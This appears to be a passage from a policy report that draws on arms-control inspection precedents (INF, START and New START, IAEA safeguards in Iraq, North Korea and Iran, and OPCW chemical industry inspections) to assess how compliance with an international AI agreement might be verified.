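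Reciprocity affected almost every part of the inspections. At Votkinsk, Soviet officials frequently raised the treatment of their colleagues in Magna, Utah, and the American commanders flew there to see it for themselves. The two countries' rights to stay were also linked. After the second year, both would lose their gate inspections if neither assembled a missile resembling a banned one for 12 months. Soviet inspectors could stay in Utah because their own country kept building SS-25s.

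Although each side depended on the other, the Americans' X-ray machine, CargoScan, was not ready for use until January 1990, 18 months after the inspectors arrived. The Americans considered it essential for telling the two missiles apart, but Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, the equipment and the operating procedures. The Federation of American Scientists account describes a serious dispute over its installation and first use. An AI treaty that relied on new monitoring equipment could face similar delays, since the host would want to know everything the equipment could record.

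### Visits at short notice

Gate monitoring covered one factory in each country. Each side could also make short-notice inspections of other declared sites, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival but named the site only after its team had landed. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving that site and nine hours to get the team there. The team could have up to ten members and had 24 hours to inspect the site.

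For its own protection, the host also reviewed the list of inspectors in advance, could reject names, and took any photographs itself at the inspectors' request. These rules let inspectors check a count without moving freely around the base.

With the other types of inspection included, the United States made 540 inspections and its treaty partners made 311, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). A State Department fact sheet (2001) gives 851 for the United States and 540 for the other side. Since 851 is the sum of 540 and 311, the fact sheet probably gave the total as the American figure. The Americans had more sites to visit because the Soviet Union had declared 133 and the United States only 31.

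The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by May 1991. Inspections ended on schedule on May 31, 2001, although the treaty's ban on missiles had no time limit. The treaty then depended on satellites and other outside methods of monitoring until it collapsed in 2019.

### Contractors on a government team

Most of the Americans at Votkinsk worked for a private company, which could supply up to 23 of the 30 people there. In June 1988 the US government awarded a $1.8 million contract to Hughes Technical Services, a subsidiary of the aircraft maker Hughes, to operate and maintain the monitoring equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, officials wanted to keep the new inspection agency small and thought contractors suited a permanent post abroad.

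By September 1988 all 23 were at the site. They included engineers, electronic technicians, linguists and data specialists, but also physician assistants and chefs, so fewer than 23 handled inspections. Military officers commanded the site and dealt with Soviet officials.

The treaty allowed this arrangement because it required inspectors to be citizens of the inspecting country but did not require them to be government employees. Votkinsk would still count as party-on-party under the Uppsala categories, and this is right because the American government hired the firm, assigned its work and received the results, while the inspected factory had no commercial leverage over the firm. The Soviet Union would also have had no reason to regard an American defense contractor as neutral.

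Votkinsk is thus a precedent for hiring contractors for technical work, but a poor one for asking a private firm to certify compliance. The contractors' work was also unusually well suited to delegation, because they compared measurements with agreed figures while a Soviet escort watched. Reviewing a developer's code would require far more judgment.

### From START to New START

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. The United States worried about Soviet missiles on trucks and trains, which could move around a vast territory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*, counting these missiles outside the assembly plant made it harder to hide extra ones. Inspectors also visited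 bases at short notice to check how many warheads individual missiles carried.

START entered into force on December 5, 1994, and American inspectors began monitoring under it at Votkinsk the following month. They also monitored a plant at Pavlohrad in Ukraine until May 1995. Contractors remained part of the team, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran the American operation. The new treaty did not allow X-ray imaging.

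Russia had a matching right at a missile plant in Promontory, Utah, but had not used it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The right lapsed in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped producing the missile made there. After the Russians left Magna a month later, only Russia had foreign inspectors living beside a missile factory to monitor its gates, though the treaty text was still reciprocal.

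That arrangement lasted until START expired in December 2009. The United States wanted to continue the monitoring but Moscow refused, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009), and the last 20 inspectors left, ending a 21-year American presence. One possible reason for the refusal is that Russia no longer had inspectors in Utah whose position it needed to protect. Republicans warned that the departure would cripple the US ability to police Russian compliance, The Washington Times (2009) reported. But Brookings' *The End of START* called the loss of a good count of mobile missiles "probably a soluble problem".

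New START, in force from February 5, 2011, replaced the inspectors at the gate of Russia's Votkinsk missile plant with advance notices and satellite monitoring. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left the plant, and each missile carried a unique identifier. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* also describes a quota of 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. The other eight were at sites with only non-deployed weapons.

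Ten missiles is a small sample when each side could deploy up to 700 missiles and bombers. If inspectors choose at random and a share *f* of the missiles carry too many warheads, the chance of finding at least one violation in a year is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>10</sup>

The chance of finding a violation is 65 percent if 10 percent of missiles are in violation, but only about 10 percent if 1 percent are. A small quota of inspections can therefore deter large-scale cheating but not an isolated violation. That may be enough for warheads, since a few extra would hardly change the balance between two large arsenals. A single forbidden training run could matter much more, so inspectors of AI facilities could not rely on so small a sample.

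The United States and Russia both used all 18 inspections in the first year of New START, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They agreed to pause visits during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. Russia turned back an American team in August 2022. It argued that sanctions and travel restrictions after its invasion of Ukraine kept its inspectors out of the United States, a claim that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disputes. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June.

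The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no successor. Its inspections had depended on the political relationship between the two governments. Reciprocity gave each government a reason to treat the other's inspectors well, but once one stopped admitting them, the other could do little except stop too.

### Two parties or the whole world

For an agreement between the United States and China alone, party-on-party inspection has by far the stronger precedent. Both countries have frontier AI facilities, so each would inspect the other while having facilities of its own to protect. Officials could limit exposure by adapting the Votkinsk approach and counting chips as they leave a factory or enter a data center, without seeing what runs inside.

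Gate monitoring worked for missiles because they are large and have to leave by road or rail. A trained AI model can be sent out over a network, and counting chips would not show what they had computed. New START's inspections of covered warheads are a better precedent for checking computations, because inspectors could confirm the number of warheads without seeing their design. However, nobody has yet shown that the evidence inspectors would need from an AI facility can be separated as cleanly from what the host wants to keep secret.

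The American and Chinese governments would also need other countries' consent to inspect the data centers that their companies run abroad. INF inspectors visited American missile sites in five Western European countries and Soviet sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, whose governments had agreed to admit them. Beijing may also be less willing to begin negotiations than Moscow was. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) quotes China's disarmament ambassador as refusing nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage".

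A worldwide agreement would have many more parties than the INF Treaty, though that treaty also grew when the Soviet Union broke up and its successor states took over its obligations. The State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes new arrangements for costs, entry points and communications with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, with one inspectable site each, chose not to take part in inspections, which the five other parties continued to carry out themselves.

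Most members of a worldwide AI agreement would have few large facilities and no inspectors of their own. They would need an institution they trusted, so Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new one. Chennery and colleagues would build toward an international inspectorate while relying on "bilateral government-to-lab oversight" in the near term. Such oversight may be a sensible first step, but it involves governments checking companies, so data on states inspecting other states can't support it.

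The United States and China could instead inspect each other first and leave a treaty body to inspect the other members. Those members would have to decide how much to trust the two countries' reports on each other, especially when both wanted to preserve the agreement.

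## The nuclear record: international inspectors and the state's right to refuse them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected states worldwide for longer than any other organization. Founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, it checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors report through a director general to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires all its members except the five it recognizes as nuclear powers to accept these inspections.

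In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards, its term for these checks, in 190 states, and its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. They spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 11 days per site. The Agency has a few hundred inspectors and a regular safeguards budget of roughly €150 million a year.

### From a declaration to a yearly conclusion

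Most states without nuclear weapons have an agreement based on the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, a model text from the early 1970s. The state first reports all its civilian nuclear material and describes the facilities that hold it. The Agency divides each facility into "material balance areas", where it can measure the material that enters, leaves and remains. The state then reports every change in the inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred.

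Operators periodically measure their whole stock, and the Agency compares the result with the records:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg. It should have 1,050 kg left. If it has 1,046 kg, the missing 4 kg could be measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft, so the Agency has to report both the amount and how accurate its measurements are. The compute accounting Scher and Thiergart propose for AI chips uses a similar subtraction.

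Inspectors can check the operator's figures by making their own measurements, checking the calibration of instruments and obtaining duplicates of samples. In March 2022, while verifying the dissolution of 302.7 kg of natural uranium at a plant in Isfahan, they found less uranium than Iran had declared. Iran confirmed the shortfall and sent corrected accounts, which the IAEA rejected. The two sides were still discussing the discrepancy 20 months later, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023).

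Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor a site between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, they can rely on their earlier measurement of its contents. The Agency needs the state's agreement to install this equipment, and a camera is of little use if inspectors can't see its recordings. In 2023 Iran voluntarily let the Agency put cameras in workshops that made centrifuge parts, but withheld the recordings.

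Once a year, the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state, and the wording depends on how much it could check. In the 2024 results, republished by Energy Jobline (2025), 31 states had a standard agreement but no Additional Protocol (a supplement that gives inspectors wider access). For these states, the IAEA concluded only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. It drew the same limited conclusion about another 61 states because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. It drew no conclusion about three treaty members that had no agreement in force. The IAEA has also stopped drawing conclusions about states that have little nuclear material and still use an outdated exemption from most inspections. Other governments take the IAEA's assurances seriously partly because it is willing to withhold them.

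### What the standard agreement allows

The model agreement provides for three types of inspection.

| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | To check the state's first report and later changes, or material crossing its border | Places where the first report or a related inspection indicates nuclear material, or where a shipment is packed or unpacked | One week, or 24 hours for shipments |
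| Routine | To compare reports with records, verify the material and look into discrepancies | Only "strategic points" agreed in advance, and the records | 24 hours for plutonium and uranium enriched above 5 percent, usually one week for the rest |
| Special | To follow up a reported loss, or information from the state that the Agency considers inadequate | Additional places, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after consulting the state |

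The Agency can make some routine inspections without notice. It must choose these at random and, where practicable, tell the state roughly when to expect them.

The agreement also limits how much routine inspection a state must accept. For a reactor, the annual maximum is 50 inspector-days. For other facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, it is

maximum inspector-days = 30 × √E

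where E is the amount of material in effective kilograms, a unit that gives more weight to highly enriched uranium. The maximum is never set below 450 days. A plant with 400 kg of plutonium could therefore expect up to 600 inspector-days a year, and one with four times as much could expect 1,200.

Other rules protect the host state's secrets. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises if the state requests this. Inspectors cannot operate equipment, and the state's officials may escort them as long as this causes no delay. A state can also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that its treaty commitments allow, such as submarine fuel. It must tell the IAEA, but it need not disclose classified details of that use.

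### How a state accepts or refuses an inspector

Before an inspector can work in a country, the director general sends its government the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The government has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also object at any time after that, and the director general must then withdraw the designation and propose someone else. The model agreement does not require the state to give a reason. After accepting an inspector, the state must issue any visa as quickly as possible.

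The state also has to grant the immunities inspectors need to do their work. Under a general agreement on the Agency's privileges, a host state may not prosecute inspectors for their official acts, arrest them during a mission or seize their papers. These immunities help only inspectors whom the state has already admitted, and a private auditor would not have them unless a treaty granted them.

If a state repeatedly refuses inspectors and this impedes inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". The model agreement sets no number of refusals that counts as a violation. The Board can demand urgent action from the state, and it can find that the Agency cannot verify that no material has gone missing. It may then report the state to the UN Security Council, cut off technical assistance or suspend the state's membership rights, but none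 of these measures gets an inspector into a site the state keeps closed. An arbitration panel can settle other disputes, but the state cannot use one to challenge the Board's finding.

### What Iraq hid, and the Additional Protocol

During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, and found the declared material where it should have been. They went only to the places where Iraq had declared material, and their agreement with Iraq gave them little opportunity to look for anything undeclared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much broader powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been working on enriching uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at secret sites elsewhere.

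In 1992 the Board confirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared locations, and it asked states to submit the designs of new facilities as soon as they decided to build them. In 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states adopt voluntarily. A state that adopts it also declares uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for buildings on a site they are already visiting. They can also swab surfaces for traces of uranium.

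The protocol also changed how inspectors are designated. The director general notifies the state of each new inspector, and if the state does not object within three months, the inspector counts as accepted. The state must also provide visas that allow repeated entry for at least a year. A government can still reject an inspector, but it can no longer block one by not replying.

Iran's case shows what the wider access can achieve. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021, and in 2019 and 2020 the Agency used this access to visit three undeclared places that routine inspections would not have covered. Satellite images had shown scraping and landscaping at one of them, Turquzabad, since November 2018, and Iran had demolished most of the buildings at another, Varamin, in 2004. Samples from all three contained uranium particles from human activity. The Agency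 concluded that Varamin had been an undeclared pilot plant for processing uranium until 2003, while Iran maintained that no nuclear work had taken place there.

In a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union calls Additional Protocols "indispensable" for assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material. But the protocols are optional, so the states that most need the extra scrutiny can decline it.

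### Inspectors from other public bodies

The Agency also uses the work of regional and national inspectors. Every state with a standard agreement must run its own system for accounting for nuclear material. The Agency must make full use of this system and avoid duplicating it, but also take independent measurements. When it decides how intensively to inspect, it considers how promptly the state reports, how well the reports match its own findings and how independent the accounting system is of plant operators. A state with a good national system can therefore expect fewer visits.

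Euratom, the European nuclear community set up in 1957, has the strongest inspectorate of this kind. Its inspectors are European Commission officials, who visited European nuclear plants before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. According to the preamble of the later agreement with the IAEA, reproduced by Law Insider, member states said when they signed the treaty that its safeguards must leave their rights and obligations toward Euratom intact. In 1992 the two inspectorates agreed to share equipment and coordinate their visits more closely, but each still draws its own conclusions.

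Euratom also has powers against refusal that the IAEA lacks. The Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice to order an obstructed inspection, and it can penalize companies directly. But Euratom's members have accepted a common court and common law in many other fields, and the parties to a new AI treaty would be very unlikely to integrate that closely.

Argentina and Brazil, which once had rival nuclear programs, created a joint agency called ABACC in 1991. It sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine facilities and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, so the two countries inspect each other through a permanent institution. Both also accept international inspectors under a four-way agreement with ABACC and the IAEA. Outsiders might suspect two neighbors of protecting each other, and the IAEA's presence gives them a separate reason for confidence.

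Japan comes closest to delegating inspections to a private body. Since about 2000 its government has assigned much of its domestic safeguards inspection to the Nuclear Material Control Center, a nonprofit foundation whose staff are not civil servants. But the government designated the foundation by law, pays for the inspections and receives the results, so a power company cannot choose a more lenient inspector the way a company can choose its auditor.

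Euratom and ABACC are public bodies, and Japan's foundation works under a regulator, so none of these cases is a precedent for private certification. More importantly, the IAEA does not substitute their conclusions for its own. It examines records, measures material, judges discrepancies, and looks for undeclared activity in states that have an Additional Protocol. A treaty body for AI could copy this division of labor only if it had enough expertise to check other inspectors' work.

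### North Korea ends inspections

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency soon found that their samples did not match the plutonium production it had declared. In February 1993 the Agency asked for a special inspection of two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Agency's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, but the inspection never took place.

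A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production and let inspectors stay to monitor the freeze. When the deal collapsed, North Korea removed their seals and cameras and expelled them at the end of December 2002. The following month it announced for the second time that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another deal, but North Korea expelled them in April 2009 and has not let them back.

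The Agency's measurements showed within a year that North Korea's declaration was false, an achievement given the inspectors' limited access, but the Agency could not compel North Korea to explain the discrepancy. North Korea's expulsion of the inspectors in 2002 did at least give other governments a clear warning, nearly four years before its first nuclear test.

### Iran removes the specialists

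Iran has been a harder case because it has refused inspectors while remaining in the treaty. Its safeguards agreement took effect on May 15, 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974).

On September 16, 2023, Iran, which had already removed one inspector, withdrew the designations of several more at once. Iranian state media said there were eight, all from France and Germany (The National, *US, France, UK and Germany urge Iran to reverse nuclear inspectors ban*, 2023). A diplomat quoted by Dawn (2023) said this left no French or German inspectors on the team, which already had no Americans or Britons.

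Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, condemned the decision that day in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023). He said it removed about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, including people with unique knowledge of enrichment, but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it.

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, reportedly explained that the inspectors came from three European countries with "harsh political behaviors". Grossi called it "extreme and unjustified" to link inspectors to their home governments' statements. The inspectors worked for the Agency and had no part in French or German policy. Iran could still single them out by nationality, because the designation procedure requires the Agency to report each inspector's nationality. Working for an international body did not make them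 neutral in Iran's eyes, or at least did not stop Iran from using them to retaliate.

Grossi wrote to Eslami in October that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections. The Board can act on repeated refusals if they impede inspections. Eslami replied that Iran was within its rights and that Grossi's claim had no legal basis. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals (IAEA, 2025). That November, Iran offered to consider four new experienced inspectors but ruled out anyone it had removed. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) that the withdrawals were still seriously affecting the Agency's work.

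Inspections continued throughout this dispute, so Iran reduced their quality without openly ending them. A state could do the same to an AI inspectorate that depended on a few specialists.

### Access after the 2025 strikes

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA itself stopped inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety.

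Iran then made the inspectors' return much harder when its president signed a law on July 2 suspending cooperation with the Agency. Iran cited safety and the Agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The Agency maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

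In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. Ten weeks later, on November 20, the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day. In February 2026 Iran wrote that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and would be inconsistent with its security. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, and the Agency stopped its remaining field work.

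By early June, inspectors had returned to one site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The table summarizes access in the preceding months, as described in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

| Iran's declared nuclear facilities | Number | Inspected? |
|---|---|---|
| Held nuclear material and were damaged in June 2025 | 7 | No |
| Damaged reactor under construction, with no nuclear material | 1 | No |
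| Enrichment plant whose exact location the Agency does not know | 1 | No |
| Unaffected by the June 2025 strikes | 13 | Only at Bushehr |

Iran's ambassador to the Agency argued in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Unexploded bombs and unstable tunnels would be a good reason to delay visits to those sites, but the Agency also could not enter ten facilities that the strikes of June 2025 did not touch. Four Western governments told the Board that the Agency saw no technical or safety reason to stay away from the damaged sites, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Iran's broader worry about security is more credible while the war is unresolved. Inspectors would learn which equipment and uranium had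 survived, and the United States, which bombed the sites, has a seat on the Board that receives their findings. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that a state will refuse inspections when evidence of its compliance would also help an enemy choose targets.

For a few days in June 2026, inspectors seemed close to returning. Iran and the United States had signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September but nowhere else, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In a report on November 13, the Agency encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" toward letting inspectors back.

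Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. On November 29, Eslami said the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

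The Agency's main concern is Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg when the first strikes began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg in person. The stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it can no longer confirm how much of the stock survives or where it is. Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

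Even a full return of inspectors would not restore what the Agency calls "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of the material. If inspectors found only 380 of the 441 kg, they would have to decide whether bombs had scattered the rest or Iran had hidden it. That will become harder to determine the longer they are away.

### What a treaty body can do about refusal

In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against. Both can veto action by the Council, so the referral is unlikely to have much practical effect. When the Board referred Iran through much the same legal procedure in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions because its permanent members were then willing to act together.

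Iran has given inspectors the most access as part of political bargains. It applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and stopped when the IAEA Board referred it to the UN Security Council. It applied the protocol again in 2016 under a deal that lifted sanctions, then stopped in 2021 after the United States had abandoned the deal. Sanctions may have helped bring Iran to the 2015 negotiations, but the immediate effect of pressure was usually less access. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

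The Agency's permanence was still valuable. It could compare Iran's statements with decades of its own records, and governments that doubt American intelligence have a separate source for the size of the uranium stock. The Agency's formal standing made Iran's refusal a matter for 35 governments rather than a dispute between two. The Agency could also decline to vouch for what it had not seen, and the four Western governments noted in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that it could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it had been unable to verify.

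A certified private monitor might have avoided one of Iran's complaints, since Iran would not have expected an engineering firm to condemn an air strike. But Iran could have rejected the firm's French and German employees just as easily. If the firm reported to the same governments, its findings would have been just as useful for choosing targets.

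## The chemical weapons record: inspecting private industry and limiting what inspectors see

IAEA inspectors work mainly at power stations, fuel plants and research centers, which states either own or license closely. AI developers have more in common with chemical companies, which are mostly private, compete with one another and have nothing to do with weapons. International inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have inspected chemical companies since 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states. By the end of August 2025 they had made 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

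This makes the OPCW the closest precedent for inspecting AI companies under a treaty. The OPCW employs the inspectors, chooses the plants, pays for the visits from its members' contributions and receives the reports. A company's own government always acts as go-between with the OPCW.

### Declarations and plant visits

The convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and for ordinary business. It also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons. The inspection numbers in the table come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

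| Type of plant | What it handles | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Weapon ingredients with some legitimate uses, such as thiodiglycol, a solvent in inks | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Weapon ingredients that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals | 130 |

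A company that exceeds a set quantity reports to its country's "national authority", an office that every member state must have. The authority combines the companies' reports into a national declaration, which the OPCW uses to pick plants to inspect. Britain's authority, part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, handles declarations, inspections and licenses. The minister reports on its work to Parliament each year, most recently in the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

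The OPCW gives the government 48 hours' notice of a visit to a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours' notice for plants with Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals. Government escorts accompany the inspectors throughout. According to guidance from India's National Authority, the escorts must protect the plant's confidential information and clear up any doubts that arise. The inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They have up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 hours at the others, unless the host agrees to more.

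The convention also caps how many Schedule 3 and unlisted plants the OPCW may visit in one country each year:

maximum visits = 3 + 5 percent of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower

A country with 100 such sites can expect at most eight visits, or 8 percent of its sites, while a country with 1,000 can expect at most 20, or 2 percent. The countries with the largest chemical industries therefore have the smallest share of their sites inspected. A similar cap in an AI treaty would favor the United States and China, which have the most AI facilities to inspect.

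### Inspectors on seven-year terms

The OPCW's 200 inspections in 2025 took place in 39 countries. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would restore its level before the COVID-19 pandemic. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) pressed for that return, and the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties* welcomed it. But in March 2026 the director-general warned that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing that year's plan.

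The OPCW has about 500 staff, fewer than 200 of them inspectors. It describes itself as a "non-career organisation" and, with few exceptions, limits professional staff to seven years (OPCW, 2025). Tirole's model of collusion supports this kind of turnover, but a short term could also make inspectors more anxious to please a future employer in the industry they inspect.

The OPCW's director-general reported in *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that the limit made it hard to keep the right mix of technical skills. Members agreed in November 2024 to let the organization rehire former inspectors, and the director-general saw a clear improvement within months. In March 2025 they extended rehiring to other staff, for up to 20 posts at a time and normally after a three-year break. An AI inspectorate would probably have the same problem sooner,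 because its specialists' knowledge would go out of date quickly and companies could pay them far more.

Funding is a more immediate weakness. The OPCW (2025) budgeted €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. By November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its annual budget, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The United States owed €17 million for the year and had paid only 20 percent of it as of October. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December while the organization revised its plans. The OPCW's largest contributor therefore has power over its income, though inspected companies do not.

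### How industry came to accept inspectors

Chemical companies had good reason to fear this system when governments were negotiating it, because a visitor who saw a plant's layout, temperatures and raw materials might learn how a competitor made its product. From the late 1980s, governments ran trial inspections at working plants with the owners' cooperation. The trials let companies find out which records an inspector needed and which they could withhold. Britain also rehearsed short-notice inspections at its own military sites, and used the results to argue that negotiated limits on access could protect secrets without making inspections ineffective.

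Companies also took part in the negotiations. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries met government negotiators and backed a ban. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, advised US negotiators for years and then lobbied the Senate to approve the resulting treaty. The drug industry, by contrast, helped oppose the biological weapons inspection protocol, which failed in 2001.

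The chemical makers supported the convention partly out of self-interest. Its members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. The association estimated that if the United States stayed out, American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in export sales. Supporting the convention also helped companies distance themselves from poison gas and gave them a chance to influence the rules.

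They obtained strict rules on confidentiality. A state can classify the information it gives the OPCW, inspectors must sign secrecy agreements, and a Confidentiality Commission can hear disputes over leaks. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) records that the deputy director-general opened the meeting by calling these rules essential because the inspections are so intrusive. But the convention also exempts the OPCW from liability if one of its staff leaks a secret, so a company harmed by a leak has to seek compensation elsewhere.

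The rules protect companies only if the OPCW can keep outsiders out of its files. Between the council sessions of October 2025 and March 2026, it blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and reported that one advanced campaign could have reached confidential information. An inspectorate that held details of unreleased AI models would be a more valuable target than the OPCW.

The chemical makers' consent only partly predicts how AI developers would behave. Chemical companies gave up almost nothing they wanted to sell, since the convention leaves civilian chemistry alone, whereas a ceiling on training runs would restrict AI companies' main product. Trial inspections could still show AI companies how much of their fear is about losing secrets, which better procedures might relieve, and how much is about the limit itself. Trade rules could also work again if members refused to sell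 AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

The convention also allows challenge inspections of any site on a member's territory, "declared or undeclared", as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies puts it. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the treaty text that sets out the detailed procedure.

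Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection. It must name the state it suspects, identify the rule it thinks that state has broken and provide the information behind its suspicion. It must also give the site's location as precisely as possible, with a diagram and coordinates. The inspected state has no right to refuse.

Only the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, can stop the inspection. At least 31 members, three quarters of the council, must decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead. In most international bodies, a majority would have to vote for the inspection, so a small group of reluctant states could prevent it by abstaining.

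The director-general then picks a team from inspectors specially designated for this work, excluding citizens of the accusing and accused states. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country. The table gives the latest times the treaty allows at an undeclared site where the two sides disagree about its boundary.

| Hours after the team enters the country | What has to happen |
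|---|---|
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host proposes a different boundary if it objects to the requested one |
| 36 | The team reaches the boundary and can begin watching the exits and taking samples outside |
| 108 | The team enters the site |

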